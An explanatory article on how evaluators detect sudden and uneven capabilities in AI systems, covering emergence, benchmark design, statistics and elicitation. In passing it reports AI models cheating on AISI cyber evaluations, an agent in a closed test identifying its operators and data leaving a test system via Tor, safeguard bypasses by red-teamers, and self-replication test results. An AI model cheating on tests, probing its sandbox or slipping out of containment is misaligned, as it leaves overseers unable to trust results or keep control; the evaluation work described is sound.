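# How evaluators detect sudden and uneven capabilities in AI systems

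## What sudden and uneven capabilities are

A capability of an AI system is anything the system can do, such as adding two numbers, translating a letter or finding a flaw in software. Evaluators, who work at AI companies, government institutes or independent organisations, test for these capabilities. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are difficult to evaluate for two reasons. An ability can be missing from one model and well developed in the next, with little warning. A model can also do very well at one task but fail at another that most people would expect to be no harder.

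### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called a weight or parameter. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe two main stages of training in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. In pre-training, developers feed the network an enormous body of text. The network predicts the next piece of text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with what came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right continuation more probable. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the result by training it on further examples from a chosen field, or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones.

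Any ability a model has in addition or Persian grammar comes from adjustments to its weights, not from instructions someone wrote. Developers therefore have to test the finished model to learn what it can do.

Pre-training reduces an error called the loss. The loss is the average, over all the pieces of a text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that gave every correct piece a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Scale is the size of a model's training, which researchers measure in parameters, data or computation. They count computation in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. By 2025 the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, more than three hundred times as much.

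Loss falls predictably with scale. It follows a power law, roughly L = a × C^(−b), where C is the computation used in training and a and b are constants that researchers fit to smaller models. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that such curves hold over more than seven orders of magnitude. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares parameters, data and length of training to the ingredients of a chemical reaction. The loss improves predictably if all of them grow together, but a shortage of any one limits the improvement. This regularity lets a developer estimate the loss of a large training run before starting it.

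It does not let the developer work out what the model will be able to do. Any one task is a tiny slice of the text that the loss averages over, and Ganguli and colleagues liken the difference to that between a season's average temperature and the weather on a given day. A made-up case gives an idea of the proportions. If a fraction f of the text consists of three-digit sums, then

total loss = f × (loss on the sums) + (1 − f) × (loss on everything else).

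Suppose sums make up one millionth of a model's test data, and the model goes from guessing among a thousand equally likely answers to being certain of the right one. Its loss on the sums falls from about 6.9 to 0, but its total loss falls by only about 0.000007, too little to notice on a chart. A jump in one ability is therefore compatible with a smooth curve for overall loss. Ganguli and colleagues say it is unclear why such jumps happen.

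### Benchmarks, metrics and scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers can give to many models to compare them. MMLU, for example, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from law to chemistry, each with four possible answers. A metric is the rule that turns a model's answers on a benchmark into a number, called its score. On MMLU, the metric is the share of correct answers. Blind guessing would score about 25%, and evaluators compare every score with that chance level.

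A model's score can depend heavily on the metric. Suppose a model answers 376 when asked to add 100 and 278. An exact-match metric would score this as zero, the same as an answer of −9.34, while a metric that gives credit for each correct digit would score it as two thirds.

### The 2022 definition of emergence

GPT-3's performance on three-digit addition is the standard example of a sudden ability. OpenAI trained the model in several sizes. Ganguli and colleagues report that the versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model got 80%. They report a similar jump for Gopher, a DeepMind model, on the MMLU benchmark, where every version with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30% and the version with 280 billion scored 60%.

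Wei and colleagues gave the pattern its usual name and definition. They call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They describe the change as sharp, because performance stays near chance up to some threshold of scale and then climbs well above it. They also describe it as unpredictable, because researchers could not have foreseen the climb by extending the trend from smaller models. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) credit Wei and colleagues with adding the unpredictability and the size of the jump to older ideas of emergence in physics and biology.

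A capability can rise sharply and still be predictable, which gives developers time to prepare. Even a gradual rise can surprise them if nobody thought to test the task, and Ganguli and colleagues stress how easily this happens with models that accept any input. For example, the makers of AI Dungeon, a text game, adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players soon found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic, using abilities it had from the start.

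Whether a capability counts as "present" is also a matter of judgement. Wei and colleagues place the emergence of three-digit addition and subtraction in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, where the model answered 8% of the sums correctly. That is far above chance, because guessing almost never gives the right answer, but few people would rely on a model with that accuracy for arithmetic.

Scientists in other fields use the word "emergence" differently. The physicist McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, defines it by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack, and finds that nobody has established whether emergence also requires discontinuity or unpredictability. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, would reserve the term for cases where the network has also formed new, simpler internal representations that account for the ability.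 That standard is sensible for a theory of how models work, but evaluators mostly need a definition that they can apply to test results and that covers new releases as well as larger models. For their purposes, an emergent capability is one that is absent in smaller or earlier models, present in larger or later ones, and not predicted from the earlier results.

### How common the early jumps were

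Much of the early evidence came from BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks assembled by 450 researchers. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports that scores on most of the tasks rose smoothly as models grew, but on some they stayed near zero and then jumped. The project's researchers called these jumps "breakthrough" behaviour.

Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 definition, then compiled *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, which lists 67 tasks from BIG-bench, 51 subjects from MMLU, seven tasks from individual papers and 12 ways of prompting a model that help only large ones. The list became famous, but it is weaker evidence of sudden jumps than the total suggests. Wei lists seven of the 51 MMLU subjects under the 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, another DeepMind model, and 44 under the 70-billion version, with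 no size in between. Results from two sizes a factor of ten apart cannot show whether performance jumped or rose steadily. Three researchers at Stanford later argued that the choice of metric had produced many of the jumps. Berti and colleagues also note that most of the 137 abilities have not been tested for the kind of internal mechanism that Krakauer and colleagues ask for.

All these models are now outdated. Only the largest versions of GPT-3 and Gopher scored clearly above chance on MMLU, but by the end of 2025 leading models scored above 90%.

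### Four axes along which an ability can appear

The 2022 work looked mainly at model size. Researchers took a family of models, which shared a design but differed in size, and plotted their scores against parameter count or training computation. The size at which an ability appeared depended on the model family as much as on the ability. On a BIG-bench arithmetic test, scores began to rise sharply at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and at 68 billion for LaMDA, a Google model. Wei and colleagues found 14 other BIG-bench tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM scored above chance, while LaMDA and GPT-3 models more than twice its size did not. They suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons.

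Researchers can also look for sudden gains over the course of a training run. They keep the model's size fixed and test copies saved at intervals, called checkpoints. Ganguli and colleagues mention abrupt gains of this sort on algorithmic tasks, known as "grokking".

People outside the companies usually have to rely on comparing successive releases. Between releases, a developer may change the model's size, data, post-training and surrounding software all at once. The later model may not even have had more training. Bengio and colleagues report that GPT-5 beats GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks, although OpenAI probably used less computation to train GPT-5.

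The last axis is computation at the time of use. The model produces more text before it answers, with no change to its weights. Reasoning models do this by writing out intermediate steps, which developers call a chain of thought. Bengio and colleagues cite the addition of large numbers, where accuracy jumped once researchers prompted models to go step by step. This axis interacts with size. In the experiments that Wei and colleagues reviewed, chain-of-thought prompting beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more.

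Evidence along one axis, such as model size, does not carry over to another. Suppose an evaluator has tested five sizes of one model family and found a smooth curve. The evaluator can use it to guess how a sixth size with the same recipe would perform, but not how the same model would perform after new post-training or with a hundred times the computation per question, because neither of these varied in the experiment. Similarly, a leap between two releases does not show that any single training run contained a leap. Wei and colleagues tried a common yardstick by plotting MMLU scores against perplexity, a measure derived from the loss, on a standard collection of text. For Gopher and Chinchilla, the plot looked much like the one against training computation, but the researchers warned that the match might not last as methods changed.

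Later developments support this caution. According to Bengio and colleagues, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from computation at the time of use, while most of the classic evidence on emergence concerns the scale of pre-training.

### Uneven profiles

A model has an uneven profile when it is strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find similar or easier. Many writers call this jaggedness. Few students who can win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad would miscount the apples in a photograph, but these skills don't necessarily go together in models. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores on Olympiad problems in July 2025, yet Bengio and colleagues, using evidence up to the end of that year, still list counting the objects in an image among the weaknesses of leading systems.

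A model's performance can vary widely within what looks like one subject. In a study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia, likely because most of their training text comes from Western sources. Small changes in wording can also affect performance. On some mathematics problems, accuracy fell markedly after researchers inserted a sentence irrelevant to the solution.

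Unevenness also makes jumps easy to miss. If an evaluator averages the scores on 100 tasks and one task goes from 0% to 80%, the average rises by 0.8 percentage points, well within the range expected from a routine update.

### Why evaluators care

Safeguards take time to build and are most useful if they are in place before anyone can use a dangerous ability. Developers therefore tie them to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability named in advance. This works only if someone notices that a model is approaching a threshold. Evaluators can see this coming if an ability improves smoothly as models get larger, but they get no such warning if every smaller model lacks the ability. Ganguli and colleagues point out that harmful abilities could appear as suddenly as addition did.

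It is harder to prove that a system lacks an ability than to show that it has one. A system may fail a test because evaluators used the wrong prompt or examples, and Bengio and colleagues count this problem among the main gaps in the evidence. In 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

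Unevenness also makes it harder for tests to cover enough ground. With people, a good result in one field is fair evidence about neighbouring fields, so examiners can set a short paper on a long course. Evaluators can rely on this much less with AI models. A poor score in chemistry gives little reassurance that a model is also weak in biology, and a high score on examination questions may overstate what it can do in a real laboratory or office.

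To deal with these problems, the evaluator starts with tests that cover several domains and levels of difficulty, and runs them so that the model performs as well as it can. The evaluator then maps where the model is strong and weak, compares it with earlier models to spot a jump, and checks whether the jump comes from the metric or from a change inside the model. Finally, the evaluator forecasts the next jump and decides when to raise a concern, weighing the harm of a false alarm against the harm of missing a capability.

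## Building a battery of tests

A test battery is a set of tests that covers several domains and levels of difficulty. Each question or task in it is called an item. Evaluators should prepare the items before a new model arrives, and the items should leave room for that model to score much higher or much lower than the last one.

### Which domains to test

Evaluators usually start from the harms they worry about most and work back to the skills someone would need to cause them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, had studied more than 30 leading systems by late 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for cyber security, chemistry and biology, and autonomy. The autonomy tests cover software tasks, simplified AI research, and simplified versions of the tasks involved in a model copying itself to other computers. AISI also tests whether models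 can persuade people.

Developers test much the same domains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions. OpenAI's equivalent document, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, covers cyber security, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement. Both lists include AI research because a model that is good at it could speed up the development of its successors.

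Tests of general reasoning, such as mathematics and puzzles, help evaluators interpret the other results, even though general reasoning is not dangerous in itself. If a model's cyber score jumps while its mathematics score stays flat, the likely cause is training aimed at cyber tasks or a leak of the test items. If both scores jump, the model has probably improved generally, and evaluators should expect gains in domains the battery has few tests for.

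Evaluators then need to divide each domain into skills. RepliBench, AISI's benchmark for self-replication, has 20 tests that cover obtaining a model's weights and computing power, copying the model onto that computing power and keeping it running there. On 11 of these tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. In the third quarter of 2025, the leading models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled with the later stages. An average over the 11 tests would not have shown this difference.

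Evaluators also need to keep tests of capability separate from tests of safeguards. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of results from the testing company Gray Swan, has 17 benchmarks in nine risk areas. Several measure how often an attacker can get a model to help with something it should refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra gave help with chemical weapons in 1.4% of single attempts. OpenAI rates the same model "High" for biological and chemical capability in the document that thezvi quotes, so the low rate is not evidence that the model knows little about chemistry.

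### Tiers of evidence

Evaluators can test the same domain in several ways, and the more realistic ways generally cost more.

Question sets are the easiest tests to run. AISI has one for chemistry and one for biology, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. A computer can put hundreds of questions to a model in one session, and another language model usually marks the open-ended answers. In November 2026 Business Standard reported a warning from Anthropic that these automated judges may favour longer answers, or answers from models made by the same company as the judge. A new model could therefore seem more knowledgeable just because it writes longer answers.

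Short practical challenges test whether a model can apply its knowledge. The standard form in cyber security is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Marking is easy because the model either returns the right text or doesn't. But each challenge isolates one skill. Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, argues in *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* that such tasks are very useful but cannot capture real attacks, which often combine several skills.

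Capture-the-flag challenges don't suit biology, so AISI sets long-form tasks in which the model writes a laboratory protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. A grading model marks each protocol out of ten, and a score below five means the protocol lacks at least one essential component. AISI checked the marking by having people carry out selected protocols in a laboratory.

Long simulated tasks test these skills in combination. In a cyber range, a network of computers built to resemble a real organisation's, the model has to string together many actions over hours. Most of the expense is in building the range. AISI spent five months on its hardest one, while a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

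In expert red-teaming, specialists attack or question a model without a fixed list of test items, and follow up whatever looks promising. AISI's red-teamers needed about 10 minutes to find a way round one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. Specialists' time is scarce, and results are hard to compare from year to year because they depend on who does the testing.

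Trials with human users come closest to measuring how much a model adds to what a person could do anyway, which is what matters for misuse. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write protocols for recovering a virus, some with a leading model and some with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with the model, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. Odds differ from success rates, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, this result would mean that about 54% succeeded with the model, not 94%.

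Results can differ widely between tiers. By 2025 models were well ahead of people with doctorates on AISI's biology questions, yet they struggled to design a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering, from beginning to end. A model might find the right DNA sequences in online databases but join them in the wrong order. It makes sense to run question sets and short challenges on every new version of a model, and to save the expensive tests for versions whose results on these have changed or are already high.

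### Floors, ceilings and levels of difficulty

A test has a floor, where it is too hard to tell models apart, and a ceiling, where it is too easy. A simplified calculation shows how each can mislead. Suppose all the items in a test have difficulty d, a model has ability a, and its chance of getting an item right is

1 / (1 + e^(d − a)).

Designers of school and university examinations use curves of this shape. If d is 5, and ability starts at 0 and rises by one unit with each release, the expected scores for the first nine models are 0.7%, 1.8%, 4.7%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. On a 50-item test, the first three models would get roughly zero, one and two items right, so the test's floor would hide their progress. Later models would then seem to improve suddenly, although ability grew at the same pace throughout.

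A test's ceiling hides real jumps in ability. If the next model's ability rose from 8 to 12, four times the usual step, its score would rise only from 95% to 99.9%, and the evaluator would record a minor improvement.

In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on short challenges in simulated network attack, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%. On finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, they averaged 100% and 85%. Scores this close to the ceiling can understate an improvement. Irregular reports a sharp increase in cyber capability overall, and GPT-6 Astra solved a longer scenario that no earlier OpenAI model had solved. On evasion, the two models scored 52% and 51%. Neither score was near the floor or the ceiling, so the near-tie is much better evidence that little had changed in that skill.

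Scores on a hard mathematics test can rise from near zero to near the maximum in little more than a year. FrontierMath is a set of original problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 came out in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the figure as 98% and describes the test as saturated, meaning that scores have reached its ceiling. Epoch AI also concluded that the test was saturated.

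The two scores come from different versions of Tier 4. The first had 50 problems. The second, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026), has 43 and is part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. These corrections explain very little of the rise. Even if errors had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to get right, a score of 5% on the whole set would equal only about 9% on the sound ones. But with so few readings between the floor and the ceiling, evaluators cannot tell from these two scores whether the ability grew steadily or suddenly during those 14 months.

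Evaluators can spread the items over many levels of difficulty, so that some are always in the useful middle range. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, and 42.4% on the related ExploitGym, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.3%. Evaluators can therefore still measure improvement on ExploitGym after it has become impossible on ExploitBench.

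Evaluators can also create levels within a single task. AISI's plasmid test has an easy variant, which supplies the database keys for the DNA sequences, and a hard variant, in which the model must work out which sequences it needs. A model that passes only the easy one can retrieve data but not yet plan the design. For a long task, evaluators can give credit for the stages completed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes this for The Last Ones, an AISI range whose 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones, so evaluators can measure the progress of a model that never reaches the end.

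### The AI Security Institute's ladder of cyber tests

AISI had to expand its battery of cyber tests as models became more capable. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* traces the tests from 2023, when evaluators probed models by chatting with them, to capture-the-flag challenges and then to simulated networks.

The capture-the-flag challenges have four levels, named for who could be expected to solve them: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. An apprentice has less than a year's experience, and an expert typically has more than ten years. In late 2023 the best models solved less than 9% of apprentice tasks, and two years later they solved about 50%. No model solved any expert task before April 2025. A year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of them.

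By then AISI had already begun building harder tests. In a talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that the institute had stopped relying on adapted public challenges because they were unrealistic, not complex enough, and poorly represented the monitoring a real attacker would have to evade. AISI's own cyber ranges include The Last Ones, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours, and Cooling Tower, which adds industrial control equipment.

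These lasted only until spring 2026, when Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones and a newer version finished Cooling Tower too. AISI concluded that networks without defences would soon no longer distinguish between the strongest models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that AISI built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, another government body.

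The hardest of them, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no route planted for an attacker to find. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), it has three separate groups of Windows systems, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. The model has to recover a scrambled copy of the main administrator's password from the research systems. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

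In the results AISI published on 1 December 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying the range "was solved the first time we used it".

GPT-5.6 Sol scored at the floor of Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both scored at the ceiling. The results show that something changed between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but not how large the change was. The success rates also cannot rank the two newer models, though time and cost can. The median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Evaluators who record measures like these from the start can still compare models after a test saturates.

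The range was also easier than AISI had intended. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's admission that a configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. AISI had also switched off one Windows security feature for technical reasons, and no human defenders were watching. The next version will have starting points both outside and inside the network, so that evaluators can distinguish breaking into the network from moving around inside it.

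### How many items

A battery with the right domains and levels can still miss a change if it has too few items, because luck affects every score. Suppose one model's true success rate on a kind of task is 2% and the next model's is 6%. That is a threefold rise, and it may be the first sign of an ability leaving the floor. The evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting it (the power of the test), and accepts a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none (the significance level). The usual approximation for the number of items per model is

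n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Here the bracket is 0.0196 + 0.0564 = 0.076, and the squared difference is 0.0016. So n = 7.84 × 0.076 / 0.0016, or about 370 items for each model.

The same formula gives the numbers for other changes:

| Earlier model | Later model | Items needed per model |
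| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 4% | about 1,140 |
| 2% | 6% | about 370 |
| 2% | 10% | about 135 |
| 40% | 50% | about 385 |
| 48% | 52% | about 2,450 |

Detecting a gain of four percentage points takes far more test items when the success rate is near 50% than when it is near zero, because chance variation is greatest around 50%.

Many practical tests have 50 items or fewer. If the earlier model gets one of 50 right, the later model has to get at least eight right for the difference to be significant at the 5% level under Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts. With 50 items each, a true rise from 2% to 6% would be significant in only about three comparisons out of 100, a rise to 10% in about 19, and a rise to 20% in nearly 80. A 50-item test is therefore enough to detect a leap like GPT-3's from 8% to 80% in three-digit addition, but close to useless for early warning. Even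 a score of zero doesn't rule out some ability, since a model with a true success rate of just under 6% has a one in twenty chance of failing all 50 items.

The formula assumes that the items are independent. AISI normally repeats each task ten times per model, which gives a better estimate for those tasks, but the sample is still 37 tasks, not 370. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, so we can be 95% confident that its success rate on that task is above roughly 78%. But those 12 runs count as only one item of evidence about company networks in general.

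If two models are tested on the same items, the evaluator can look only at those where the results differ, which in the best case roughly halves the number needed. AISI has also released a tool called optstop, which stops testing wherever the estimate is precise enough. But long tasks remain scarce because they are so expensive to write. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* relies on a suite with only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the suite has too few tasks at the lengths where the newest models need testing.

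### Which people to compare with

A model's score means little until the evaluator knows how people do on the same questions. On AISI's question sets, specialists with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The institute reports models' scores relative to these baselines, so a model that beats the 38% baseline by 60% has scored about 61%, not 98%.

For practical tasks, the time an expert needs is often a more useful baseline than the success rate. AISI labels each task in its main cyber suite with this time, and the research organisation METR does much the same for software tasks. AISI timed people on just over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It has only a few measured times for the six longest tasks, because few experts can spare whole working days. Errors in the estimates would therefore make the hardest tasks look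 easier or harder than they are.

The human baseline should also cover every difficulty level, because a comparison on easy tasks alone can hide a gap on harder ones. In April 2025 the training company Hack The Box held a contest between AI teams and 403 human teams. Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) reports that the AI teams roughly matched the human teams on the easy challenges, solving 19 of 20, but fell far behind on the final, multi-step ones. Hack The Box was promoting its own testing product, but the pattern agrees with AISI's results from that year.

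Evaluators can recruit experts to test whether a model could replace scarce skill. To test what a model adds for someone without that skill, they can recruit novices with internet access, as in AISI's protocol trial.

### Private items and faulty items

A public test item can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then recall the answer instead of working it out. Gray Swan keeps its items private for this reason, and AISI wrote its chemistry and biology questions privately. AISI also withholds details of its most dangerous tasks to avoid helping anyone cause harm. When OpenAI suspected that GPT-6 Astra's training data included old software flaws, it built a new version of ExploitBench from flaws discovered in the previous three months. New items like these are convincing only until people write about them, because that writing can also end up in training data.

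When test items are kept secret, outsiders cannot find mistakes in them. Mistakes are common even in well-known tests. SWE-bench Verified gives models real problems from open-source software and runs automatic checks on their repairs. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its problems, chosen because models often failed them. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of these had checks that rejected correct repairs. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

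Checks that reject correct work lower a model's score, and problems seen in training raise it. The 138 problems made up 27.6% of the benchmark, which means it has 500 problems, and at least 82 of them, about 16%, have faulty checks. A model that could repair everything might therefore score only about 84%, and an evaluator who took 100% as the ceiling would think it still had room to improve. Together the two faults can also produce a false jump, because a model that remembers the expected repair will pass a faulty check that a more skilled model with its own correct repair would fail.

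Other faults can also raise or lower scores. A wrong answer in the marking key lowers the score of a model that answers correctly, while a check that is too lax raises every model's score. Cheating also raises scores, and in July 2026 AISI reported finding it in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A configuration error like the one in Zero Energy makes a task easier, but one that breaks a necessary tool can make the task impossible and give every model the lowest possible score.

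Evaluators can catch many of these faults before they test a model. Inspect Cyber, AISI's framework for writing cyber tests, encourages test writers to verify that each task has a solution. Human baselines also help, since an item that all the experts get "wrong" in the same way probably has a faulty answer key. After the test, the most suspicious items are those that strong models fail and weaker models pass.

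### What no battery covers

A battery of any size contains only tests that somebody thought of. For example, more tests of fantasy role-play would not have shown the makers of AI Dungeon what its players found.

Open-ended probing fills part of this gap. Evaluators give a model freedom and watch what it does, rather than setting it a question with a right answer. In April 2026 AISI described putting OpenClaw, a program that lets an AI model act on its own, into a closed test environment to see what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite precautions, it identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. Public contests involve many more people in the probing. Gray Swan has held 19 contests since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations and more than $1 million in prizes, although contestants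 mostly look for ways past safeguards rather than for new abilities.

Evaluators can also find unexpected abilities that no test item measures by reading the full record of an ordinary test instead of only its score. The Zero Energy score depended on whether the model obtained the administrator's password, but the records showed the two Astra models forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. While OpenAI was running its new version of ExploitBench, GPT-6 Astra found and used two previously unknown software flaws.

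Reports from use come last because they depend on people already having the model. AISI has studied what tasks people give AI agents by analysing 177,000 tools that people have built for the agents. Such records show which abilities people find useful enough to build on, but not those that users keep to themselves or have not yet discovered. When a report or a probing session reveals an unfamiliar ability, evaluators can write test items for it and run them on older models as well, to learn whether the ability is new or had gone unnoticed.

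## Running the tests so that they show what a model can do

A model may score low because it cannot do the task or because the test failed to bring out an ability it has. A developer who wrongly concludes that the ability is missing may release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) says that a model "exhibits" a capability if it gives good responses across a representative set of inputs. The model "possesses" the capability if it would give such responses with some reasonable prompt, where a reasonable prompt is one that does not supply the ability. For translating French words, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not. A model may therefore score low on a capability it possesses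 only because nobody has found the right prompt.

A model may also score low because it refused the task or because a broken tool made the task impossible. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that tests of AI agents depend on many pieces of software, any of which can have bugs. Evaluators can find many of these problems by reading the transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did.

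### The means of elicitation

Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools, repeated attempts and extra training to bring out what a model can do. According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, research has found that elicitation can improve a model's performance about as much as using five to twenty times as much computation in training. Poor elicitation can therefore make a new model look no better than a much older one.

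The simplest method is to change the prompt, for example by asking the model to plan its work or divide the task into steps. Small details can matter. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Perez and colleagues that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Evaluators can also put a few worked examples in the prompt to show the model what kind of answer is expected. They need to try these methods again on each new model, because a prompt that didn't help earlier models may help a later one. When chain-of-thought prompting was new, for instance, it helped only the larger models.

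Evaluators can give the model tools, such as a command line or a program for running code, so it can test its work and correct mistakes. The harness, the software around the model, supplies these tools and determines how much of its earlier work the model can see. AISI turns on internet access in some of its cyber tests because a capable human attacker would have it.

Released models usually refuse dangerous requests, and refusals count as failures in the score. Developers therefore make "helpful-only" versions without the training that teaches a model to refuse. Many companies also run separate filters that block dangerous output, and AISI can switch these off as a trusted testing partner. The resulting score shows what the model can do if its safeguards fail, not what an ordinary customer can get from it. Such tests also need a secure environment. During one, AISI's monitoring caught data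 leaving a test system through the anonymity network Tor.

The most powerful method is fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples of the task. It can overcome both refusals and bad habits. But a very large fine-tuning run can also teach the model something new, and the score then measures what someone with access to the weights could train the model to do.

How much effort evaluators should put into eliciting a model's capabilities depends on whose use of the model they are trying to predict. A novice using a chatbot will not build a harness for it, but a well-funded criminal group might. AISI suggests matching the elicitation to the skill, knowledge and computing resources of the people who might misuse the model.

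### Repeated attempts

A model that usually fails may still succeed if someone lets it try often enough. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 5% success rate on a task has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of failing all of 20 attempts, and so about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

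This is the relevant figure for someone who needs only one success, can recognise it, and loses little by failing, such as a hacker testing attacks on a private copy of some software. The 5% figure is more relevant if the first failed attempt would alert the defenders, if checking an answer takes weeks of laboratory work, or if a company wants to rely on every answer.

Evaluators should measure the effect of repeated attempts directly, because they cannot work it out from an average score. Suppose a model scores 5% on a test of 100 tasks. If it has a 5% chance of solving any task on each attempt, it would solve about 64 of them when given 20 attempts at each. If it always solves the same five tasks and never the others, it would still solve only five.

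Readers of published results also need to know how many attempts a model was allowed. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on the reverse-engineering part of SRE-Bench. A model with a 70% chance of solving each task on any one attempt would get about the same score.

Scores can also depend on whether the model learns that an attempt has failed. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, models could submit up to 999 answers to a task. In one condition the software confirmed only that it had saved the answer, and in the other it reported whether the answer was correct. Repeated submission raised scores on every benchmark. Feedback on correctness helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair. Programmers often have automatic tests that provide this feedback, but someone with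 a difficult question about history usually has no such check.

### Computation per attempt

Evaluators normally limit how many tokens (short pieces of text) a model can read and write during a task. This saves money but can hide abilities. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks in its suite of short cyber challenges only when the limit was at least 10 million tokens, and some of these tasks needed up to 50 million. On two software benchmarks, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

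A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that models use thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's task, and billions on a week's work. No model finished The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour cyber range, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

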